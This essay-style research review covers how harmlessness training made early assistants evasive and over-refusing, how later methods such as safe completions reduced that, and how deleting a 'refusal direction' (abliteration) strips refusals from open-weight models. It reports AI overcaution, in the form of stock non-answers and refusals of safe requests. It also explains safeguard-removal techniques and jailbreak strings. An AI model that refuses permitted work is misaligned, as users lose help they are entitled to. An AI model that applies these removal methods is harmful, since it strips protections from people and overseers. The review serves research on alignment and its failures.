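Bai and colleagues warned that conclusions from small models could be wrong for large ones. In their experiments, training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered small models' scores on general language tests but raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. Every model in the 2026 study has well under 13 billion parameters.

The 2026 results weakly suggest the same trend. On new comparisons from the training dataset, the smallest SmolLM2 model trained on both values was about 6 points less accurate than the average of the two specialists. The gap was about 4 points for the middle size and 1 point for the largest. GPT-2 showed no such trend, although the results for its largest version also varied erratically between random seeds.

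Larger reward models can do well on both values at once. The best model in Lambert and colleagues' ranking, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 92.2% on safety. Answering is the correct choice on about a third of the safety items, so a model that always favoured refusals would have scored only about 66%. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that a model with 340 billion parameters scored 71.2% on chat and 87.5% on safety, where chance is 50%.

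Developers have nevertheless found it useful to train separate reward models for different values. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one for helpfulness and another for safety because a single model might struggle with both. Each was also trained on some of the other kind of data, and neither scored below chance on the other value. The helpfulness model scored 71.0% on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, close to the safety model's 74.7%. The safety model, trained with only 10% helpfulness data, scored 55.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, little better than guessing.

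Some evidence also suggests that the tension persists among strong models. *RMB* (2024) reports that reward models that rank high on helpfulness tend to rank lower on harmlessness, and attributes this partly to an intrinsic conflict between the aims. Rankings are weak evidence of such a conflict, because two models can swap places while both score well, and the models differ in training data as well as ability.

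Larger models lose less performance when they learn both values, but even at 52 billion parameters, training on only one kind of comparison reversed the model's choices on the other. This is evidence against the claim that interference between neurons is the main problem, since a model trained on one value has no second objective to interfere with. The reversal has to come from what the model learns from the comparisons and how it generalises.

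*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited those comparisons and found that they had quality problems and lacked an adequate concept of harmlessness. It also showed that training on them could produce exaggerated caution that varied between demographic groups. The reward models of 2022 and 2026 both used this dataset, as did the safety training in the neuron study by Chen and colleagues. None of these experiments can therefore distinguish a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness from a conflict between two particular sets of labels.

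## Why early harmlessness-trained assistants became evasive

The labels that taught reward models to favour refusals also shaped the assistants trained with those reward models. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues noticed that many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, the assistants recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Such evasiveness, which gives the user a stock non-answer with no reasons and no real help, made the assistants much less useful.

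Some evasiveness survived in the group's final assistant. When the researchers asked who the most beautiful person was, it replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no opinion. Yet it answered fully and sympathetically when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy, which is surely a more sensitive topic.

### Trained on both values, but too far on one

Bai and colleagues trained these assistants on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and reported no assistant trained on harmlessness data alone.

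Bai and colleagues concluded that their assistants became evasive because training had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. They compared the reward model's scores for an assistant's replies with its scores for the responses in the training data. As training went on, the scores for replies to provocative prompts reached the top of the range found in the data, while the scores for replies to ordinary requests stayed well within it. By changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, they could produce assistants that avoided almost every sensitive topic or ones that nearly always engaged.

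The nearest thing to a harmlessness-only assistant comes from a later experiment in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which trained assistants on a helpfulness score minus a weighted penalty for harm, with weights as high as 100. With weights of 5 or more, the assistants became more harmless but less helpful. Helpfulness was still rewarded in every case, though. Without that reward, an assistant could presumably do well by declining every request.

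### What the harmlessness comparisons taught

Training overshot on harmlessness partly because refusing is easy to learn. Bai and colleagues thought that "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on a harmful prompt. The assistant only has to recognise that a request is harmful and give the same reply every time. No single reply works for helpfulness, because different questions need different answers. And if refusing is the least harmful possible reply, an assistant that already refuses can learn little from more data of the same kind.

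The way the group collected its comparisons made this worse. At each turn, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses. This also identified the better response, but the conversation always continued from the worse one. As a result, the data contained examples of what to avoid but none of an assistant handling a hostile user well over several turns. Bai and colleagues wrote that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might be like.

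In early trials, crowdworkers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and pick the least harmful response at the same time.

The age of the harmlessness data probably contributed too. About 42,000 of the 44,000 comparisons used responses from the group's first model, which had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The group later collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons with its improved assistants, but no harmlessness comparisons. Raters therefore had few chances to choose between two good replies to a harmful request.

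*Beyond the Safety Bundle* reports an audit of about 4,200 conversations whose final response a crowdworker had judged the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% of these responses were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In another 44.5%, the assistant failed to function and wrote nonsense, repeated the question or said it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse. Only one auditor judged each conversation, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but acceptable responses were clearly a small minority.

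The crowdworkers also interpreted "harmful" differently. Some tried to get the model to discuss violent crimes, while one asked what it would write with alphabet soup. Across both datasets, Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To see what a model learns from this material, the auditors trained three small language models on the helpfulness data alone and on both datasets. They then tested the models on safe and harmful prompts from XSTest.

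| Model | Refused safe prompts: helpfulness data only | Refused safe prompts: both datasets | Refused harmful prompts: helpfulness data only | Refused harmful prompts: both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.10% | 33.74% | 0.08% | 61.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.08% | 16.00% | 1.40% | 44.24% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.13% | 25.95% | 0.98% | 62.54% |

Some of these "refusals" were apologies for not understanding the question, which the auditors counted because they searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on both datasets, but in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. The models had probably copied the malfunctioning replies that won so many of the comparisons.

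The models also seem to have learned to react to particular words. After training on both datasets, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but 20% of those that mentioned older people. When the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%. Its refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%, and Pythia's refusals of safe prompts hardly changed, so these words explain only part of the problem. The auditors did not train a model on the acceptable replies alone, which would have tested more directly whether bad examples caused the caution.

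Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. They called such an assistant a "hostage negotiator" and hoped to train it by asking crowdworkers to choose the best response instead of the worst. In the meantime, they partly solved the problem of evasiveness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, but the assistant still had few examples of a good reply to a harmful request.

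### Replacing the ratings with principles

Later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies. They also noted that an assistant that always says "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. To try to remove the cause of the evasiveness, they replaced the human harmlessness ratings with ratings from a language model that applied written principles.

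The researchers began with a helpful-only model. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model suggested an app. The researchers then told it to identify what was harmful in its response and rewrite it. In the revision, it called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They drew each instruction at random from a set of 16 principles and produced four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts. They then trained a fresh language model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful responses.

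In the second stage, this new model wrote pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and another language model chose between them. One principle for choosing was to prefer the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers added these choices to their human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that reward model for reinforcement learning.

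The researchers described the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive". Crowdworkers also rated it more harmless than an assistant trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness, with little loss of helpfulness. But the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned reply to an evasive one when both were similarly harmless. In the earlier project, crowdworkers had judged only harm. The new "harmlessness" scores therefore partly measured evasiveness, which made the older kind of assistant look worse and the helpful-only model look better.

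A second measurement helps to separate harmfulness from evasiveness. The researchers had a model predict how harmful a human would rate each conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. By this measure, the assistant trained on human ratings became less harmful during training, even though its score from the crowdworkers fell in the later stages, probably because they penalized its growing evasiveness. The Constitutional AI assistant also became less harmful on this scale, so the new instruction does not fully explain its good results.

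The method did not eliminate stock phrases. An assistant trained for too long became overly harsh or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. This looks much like the old habit of recommending therapy. Changing who supplies the ratings doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because the reward model is still an imperfect measure. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

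### Treating harm as a limit

Dai and colleagues kept human raters but had them judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses once for each quality. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal with a legal warning ranks higher for harmlessness.

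The raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness choices and 66.5% of harmlessness choices, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference. A more important advantage may be that they ranked the same responses for both qualities. Two refusals can be equally safe while one is more useful, and separate rankings can record that difference. Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness ratings on ordinary tasks, so they had little data for training a model to prefer more helpful refusals.

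From the two rankings, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The safety labels fix the zero point of the cost, so harmful responses should score above zero and safe ones below it. The goal is then to make the assistant as helpful as possible while keeping harm within a limit:

maximise J_R(θ), subject to J_C(θ) ≤ 0

Here θ stands for the assistant's parameters, J_R is the average reward, and J_C is the average cost plus a constant d that makes the limit stricter or looser. A standard technique, the Lagrangian method, turns this into a problem without a separate constraint:

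min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of [ −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ) ]

The multiplier λ sets how heavily harm counts, and training adjusts it along with the assistant. λ rises while the responses are too harmful on average (J_C is positive) and falls once they are safe enough, which gives helpfulness more weight.

A made-up example shows why an adjustable weight on cost could reduce evasiveness. Suppose a bare refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −3, an explained refusal has 2 and −1, and a dangerous answer has 4 and 3. Each response's total is its reward minus the weight times its cost. If the weight is fixed at 5, the totals are 15, 7 and −11, so the bare refusal scores highest. At a weight of 0.75, they are 2.25, 2.75 and 1.75, so the explained refusal scores highest. The same is true at any weight between 0.5 and 1, but a developer wouldn't know this range in advance and it may shift as the assistant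 changes, so an adjustable weight gives the developer a way to search for it.

Dai and colleagues compared their adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and moderate weights of 1 and 2 still improved the assistant less than the multiplier did. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

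These are large gains on both values, but the original model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, had plenty of room to improve on both. The limit also applies only to the average, so several very cautious responses can offset a dangerous one.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI moved away from refusal-based training with GPT-5 in 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with that training using o3, an earlier OpenAI model. They asked o3 for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound remotely. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but gave a bare refusal when a request for the same information sounded more like a plan. The model had learned to respond to signs of the user's intent, and the wording changed those signs without changing how dangerous the answer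 would be.

The new method scores the reply instead. One reward model gives it a safety score s and another a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the final reward is their product:

r = h × s

A reply can get a high helpfulness score, h, by doing the task or by helping indirectly, such as by clearly explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, an explained refusal scores 1 and 0.6, and a dangerous answer scores 0 and 1. Multiplying each pair of scores gives rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0. With the 2022 data, "I can't answer that" was close to the best possible reply to a harmful request, but under this formula it receives almost as little reward as the dangerous answer.

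Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept everything else the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

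Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one. Human reviewers provided a more independent check, since they did not see OpenAI's content policy. On requests related to illegal activity, they found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other version's.

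This is the best evidence that the way developers taught harmlessness caused much of the evasiveness. If safety required bare refusals, replacing them should have made the model less safe. The only loss Yuan and colleagues report in this experiment was small and occurred on malicious requests about illegal activity. They think the additional failures were probably less severe.

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 is harder to interpret, because the models differ in many ways and OpenAI also changed its definition of harm. The old policy on illegal behaviour required the model to refuse anything that resembled advice for wrongdoing. The new policy's test is whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier, so it allows a general overview of how car thieves work. Some of the extra helpfulness therefore comes from a narrower definition of harm.

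*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to improve refusals without changing when the model refuses, by steering its replies towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Over-refusal in current models

Over-refusal is easier to measure than evasiveness, because a tester only has to count how often a model declines safe requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 downloadable models for both over-refusal and harmful compliance in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tests whether a model can distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

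| Model | Refused safe prompts | Gave unsafe responses to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both tests despite being small, while Airavata did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.032). Models from the same family behaved similarly across generations, so Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that training objectives matter more than size or design.

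Developers may still face a trade-off even if the correlation is near zero. Better training may improve a model on both measures, which would hide a trade-off that each developer faces in its own training. The evidence is also mixed. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench* that the original OR-Bench study of 32 models found more over-refusal in the safer ones.

Leading assistants now rarely refuse ordinary requests. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests on potentially sensitive topics and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic reports that the later Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of recent models and still responds harmlessly to most harmful requests.

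Biology is an exception. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three, and those within a set differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The number of refusals was a poor guide to judgement, since Grok 4.20 distinguished the levels of risk best but ranked only seventh in total refusals. The ranking on risk is debatable, because one of the "dual-use" prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and such a protein could be the start of a treatment.

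Anthropic's models refused far more of these prompts than most others did. But 99.8% of their refusals had the same recorded reason, and the wording seemed to come from a few templates, so Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals to the service around the models, not to the models' own reasoning. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals from Claude Fable 5 on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic, however, found very low over-refusal by the same model on prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. A high refusal rate today may therefore reflect a company's filters more than the effects of harmlessness training.

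### The cost that better teaching leaves

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues' work. Half of them attributed the loss of helpfulness to safety itself rather than to crude objectives or poor data. That explanation is mostly wrong for evasiveness, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reduced it by changing what they rewarded, without making their assistants generally more harmful.

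Over-refusal is partly a different problem, because two users can send identical messages for different reasons. If 99 of 100 people who ask a question about a virus are students and the other wants to make a weapon, no training data can teach a model to tell from the question alone who is asking. A full answer would help the person who wants a weapon as well as the students, and a refusal would fail all 99 students. A general answer would fail fewer students, but those who need the details still wouldn't get them.

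In its reply to the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 explained why it was declining, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the equipment's supplier. The reply was not evasive, and by the standards of 2022 it was an excellent refusal. But a licensed technician preparing a fireworks display would still not have received the figures they asked for.

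## What is removed when a refusal direction is deleted

Developers can reduce needless refusals by training an assistant on better examples. Anyone who has downloaded a model can use a blunter method and delete a refusal direction from it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing downloadable models, listed over 6,000 of these "abliterated" models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Many are probably copies, since 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted only 3,471 original uncensored models of every kind up to March 2026. Researchers agree that deleting the direction suppresses refusals, but they are much less sure what the direction represents, and therefore what else the deletion removes.

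### Where the direction comes from

As a language model processes a text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called an activation. Each layer uses these numbers to compute an amount to add to each one, and the final values determine what the model writes next. A list of n numbers is a vector in a space of n dimensions. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 uses 4,096 dimensions.

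Arditi and colleagues recorded models' activations as they read harmful and harmless instructions. They averaged each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. For example, if a model's activations had only two dimensions, and averaged (3, 2) on harmful instructions and (1.8, 0.4) on harmless ones, the difference would be (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Dividing by that length gives r = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that keeps only the direction.

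Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single request, such as whether it mentions a bank or a bomb, but keeps anything that differs consistently between the harmful and harmless sets. Harmful requests lead to refusals, but they also concern crime more often, and a model may represent them as dangerous or unpleasant. The difference between the two averages could reflect any of these properties.

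Arditi and colleagues therefore calculated many such vectors for each model and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing other behaviour least. They call it a "refusal direction" because of what it does, and acknowledge that it might have no simple meaning.

### A deletion in two dimensions

To find how much of r an activation x contains, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. This is the dot product, r·x. Directional ablation then subtracts exactly that much of r:

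x′ = x − r(r·x)

If the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation is x = (2, 1), then r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along r, because r·x′ = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Applying this operation throughout the model prevents the model from representing anything along r.

Now suppose the model also represents caution along (1, 0) and politeness along (0.8, −0.6). The deletion lowers caution from 2 to 0.8, but politeness stays at 1 because its direction is perpendicular to r. The closer a trait's direction is to perpendicular to r, the less the deletion changes that trait.

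For any trait with direction t, the new reading is

t·x′ = t·x − (t·r)(r·x)

The damage depends on how much the trait overlaps with r and how much of r the activation contained. Caution lost more than half its value here because r was strongly present. If a request produces an activation with no r, the deletion changes nothing. The reading can also rise when r·x is negative. With x = (1, −2), for example, r·x is −1, and caution rises from 1 to 1.6.

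Real models have far more dimensions in which to keep traits separate. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so they are almost perpendicular. Deleting the refusal direction should therefore barely affect an unrelated trait. A cosine of 0.4 between two directions in a real model might look modest, but compared with 0.016 it is a substantial overlap.

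One complication is that a value of zero along r has no special meaning. In the example, harmless requests average 1.4 along r and harmful ones 3.4. Deletion sets every request to zero, which is below even the harmless average. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) proposes setting the activation's value along r to the harmless average instead. For x = (2, 1) this gives (1.64, 0.52), so caution falls only to 1.64.

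In one model with an unusual, recurrent design, ordinary deletion of the refusal direction produced gibberish, while the corrected version produced coherent answers to harmful requests. Losing refusal could not have caused the gibberish, since the coherent version had lost it too. An edited model may therefore behave oddly because the edit pushed its activations outside their usual range, regardless of what the direction represented.

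The other complication is that the example covers a single layer. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a direction that controlled refusal and was exactly perpendicular to the usual one. Deleting either direction weakened the other in later layers, even though the formula implies that it should have had no effect. This happened because layers combine vectors in non-linear ways, so a change along r in one layer can alter components perpendicular to r in the next.

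Wollschläger and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter standard, which they applied to pairs of refusal directions. Two directions are "representationally independent" if deleting either one leaves the other just as strongly present at every layer. To claim on geometric grounds that a model's honesty survives the deletion of a refusal direction, someone would need to find a direction for honesty and test whether the two are independent in this sense.

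### Thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 downloadable chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Deleting the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals and made unsafe answers common. The researchers detected refusals by counting stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method can't distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense, so they also had a separate model judge whether each answer was safe.

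Adding the vector to a model's activations, instead of deleting it, made the model refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one edited model declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". If only deletion had worked, r might have been just one of many things a model needs in order to refuse. Since addition works too, r is enough to cause a refusal even when the request is harmless.

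The models also seem to use this direction to decide whether to refuse when no one is editing them. In the smallest model, the researchers tested a meaningless string of text that prevents refusals when added to a harmful request. The string strongly suppressed r, while random strings of the same length did not. This evidence comes from only one model and one string.

Deletion worked less well on Llama-2 models when they had their default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited 7B model gave harmful completions 22.6% of the time with the prompt and 79.9% without it. The gap was about as wide for the larger versions, at 6.9% and 61.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 4.4% and 62.9% for the 70-billion one. Alibaba's Qwen 7B showed no such gap, at 79.2% with its prompt and 74.8% without.

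If the deletion had removed every means of avoiding a harmful answer, the system prompt could not have made this difference, so Llama-2 apparently still had one. This doesn't show that it had kept its harmlessness, because its prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal, and a model that only follows instructions would follow those guidelines too. But Arditi and colleagues' further analysis suggests that the prompts' content doesn't fully explain the gap, and that the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

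### What the ability tests can show

The same team compared the models' scores before and after the deletion on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (math word problems). These are the results for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU, before → after | ARC, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 |
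| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 |

Most of these changes are within the range expected from chance, and about half are improvements. The exception is TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where scores consistently fell.

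Later work found the same stability in newer models. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports changes of at most one point on MMLU, on a test of common-sense reasoning and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The IFEval result is more relevant to the three values than an exam score, because following instructions is a large part of helpfulness.

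*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares deleting the refusal direction with deleting a random direction, as a control, in six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, deleting the refusal direction changed scores by at most 2.1 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the random direction. Deleting the refusal direction raised the score slightly in four of the six models and lowered it by no more than 0.2 points in a fifth.

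The random deletions suggest that an edited model can stay competent, but they also make the exam results weaker evidence about refusal. A model with thousands of dimensions can lose almost any one of them and still answer chemistry questions. Stable scores therefore show that general knowledge doesn't depend on r, but not that r contains only refusal. Arditi and colleagues considered each of their coherence measures flawed, so they used several.

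### Whether one direction is the whole mechanism

Even if deleting one direction stops most refusals, refusal may involve more than that direction. Several mechanisms could depend on it, just as a building's circuits all depend on its main switch.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched directly for vectors that controlled refusal, instead of subtracting averages. They found whole regions of them, shaped like cones. A cone has a set of perpendicular edges b₁ to bₙ, and contains every vector of the form

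λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative

Every vector inside the cone should suppress refusal when deleted and produce it when added. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The vectors became less reliable as the cone gained dimensions. Within the Qwen family, this happened more slowly in larger models, perhaps because they have more dimensions available.

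A cone alone doesn't establish that a model has several mechanisms, since its edges might all act through the same one. The team therefore looked for directions that met their stricter standard of independence, and found several. Each suppressed refusal better than a random vector, although each new one was weaker than the last. Deleting several together suppressed more refusals than deleting one, as one would expect if they belonged to different mechanisms.

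An optimiser that searches thousands of dimensions for directions that stop refusals might find some that the model never uses itself. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by showing that the text of a prompt alone can suppress one of their independent directions, and that such prompts got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. They also note that they optimised all the directions towards the same example answers and refusals, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

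In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse a range of jailbreaks, then analysed how its activations had shifted. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to features of the request, such as role-play or a hypothetical story, and some of them strengthened or weakened the dominant one. The researchers linked one small direction to recognising a particular type of jailbreak.

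Pan and colleagues also calculated a vector that separated refusals from compliance, much like the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. It was nearly perpendicular to each of the 100 main directions that training had changed, yet in the early layers it predicted refusals about as well as the best of them. Pan and colleagues infer that such a vector combines several safety features. If so, deleting it removes part of each, and the name "refusal direction" oversimplifies what is lost. Their method would miss abilities the model already had before the extra training, such as recognising toxic content, so it gives only a partial description of a finished assistant.

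### Eleven kinds of refusal

An assistant may decline a request because it is harmful, because it is incomplete, because it requires an ability the assistant lacks, such as playing a sound file, or because it assumes the assistant has human experiences, such as eating breakfast. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the model they report in most detail, pairs of directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

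Adding these directions had surprisingly similar effects on refusal rates. In Gemma, each of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of benign ones, up from 50% of each. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. The one for questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not human, and the one for incomplete requests made it say briefly that it was confused. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single shared control on refusal.

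That conclusion is reasonable but slightly too simple. When a model refuses nearly everything, there is no room for differences in its refusal rate. The researchers did find a similar pattern at lower strengths, though the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests did not change the refusal rate for harmful prompts, which stayed at exactly 50%.

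Deletion produced much larger differences. The researchers deleted each direction in turn and counted how many previously refused prompts the model no longer refused. They also tried a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories.

| Source of the deleted direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
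| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Needless refusals of safe prompts | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixture's direction worked far better than any single category's in every model except Qwen, where the direction for needless refusals came close. This is partly because the average of many overlapping directions is a better target for deletion than any one of them. If 11 directions have a cosine of 0.5 between each pair, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with every one of them. Deleting a single direction leaves each of the others with 87% of its length, but deleting the average leaves all 11 with only 67%.

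This also helps reconcile the 2026 results with those of 2024. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from four different collections, so their single direction was a mixture of many kinds of harm. Deleting it can be effective even if it isn't the one thing that all refusals have in common.

The low figures for individual directions need some caution, though. Joad and colleagues report that in another test, deleting the safety direction made refusals of unsafe requests collapse but left most other refusals in place. That result is hard to reconcile with 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8%, even allowing for the several kinds of refusal in the test pool. The calculations used as few as 32 prompts of each type, so some of the single-category directions may have been poor estimates.

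The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features, to see what the directions share. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to a topic or style. On this account, the 11 directions are different combinations of overlapping features. Deleting a direction removes some of the core and some of the tail, in proportions that depend on which prompts were used to find it.

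### Refusing, being wary and not knowing

The yoga example leaves it unclear what the core contains. When Arditi and colleagues added their vector, the model declined and also described yoga as dangerous. This might mean that the vector represents danger in some way, and that deleting it would make a model less able to detect real danger. Or the vector may only make the model refuse, and the model then gives the kind of reason it has learned to give when refusing. Reblitz-Richardson provides some support for the second reading, having measured a cosine of only 0.16 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal in OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS.

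Needless refusals, or over-refusals, are a useful comparison because they involve refusal without real danger. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating into French a question about making chlorine gas. The direction for over-refusals varied with the task, and its average cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction was about 0.4. Deleting the usual direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but reduced over-refusals less, so someone who deletes it to get rid of needless refusals would lose more of the necessary ones.

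In the study of criminal-law models, by contrast, needless refusals on XSTest fell to zero, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. XSTest consists mostly of safe questions that sound dangerous, whereas the translation task contains a dangerous question that the model is not supposed to answer, so the two tests may involve different mechanisms. The outcome also depends on the edit. Another edited version of the same model complied with 82.5% of harmful requests.

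Of the refusal direction's overlaps, the one with admissions of ignorance matters most for honesty. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched questions: one about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, one asking for something unsafe or private, and two similar questions that the model should answer. They then compared the direction for "I don't know" refusals with the direction for safety refusals in six models.

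The directions for safety refusals and "I don't know" refusals had a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Deleting the safety direction at that layer would leave the "I don't know" direction with only about two-thirds of its length. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised "I don't know" refusals 80% to 86% of the time, but one trained on "I don't know" refusals recognised safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that the decision to decline forms first and the reason later, with the differences between the two kinds of refusal appearing mainly in the upper layers.

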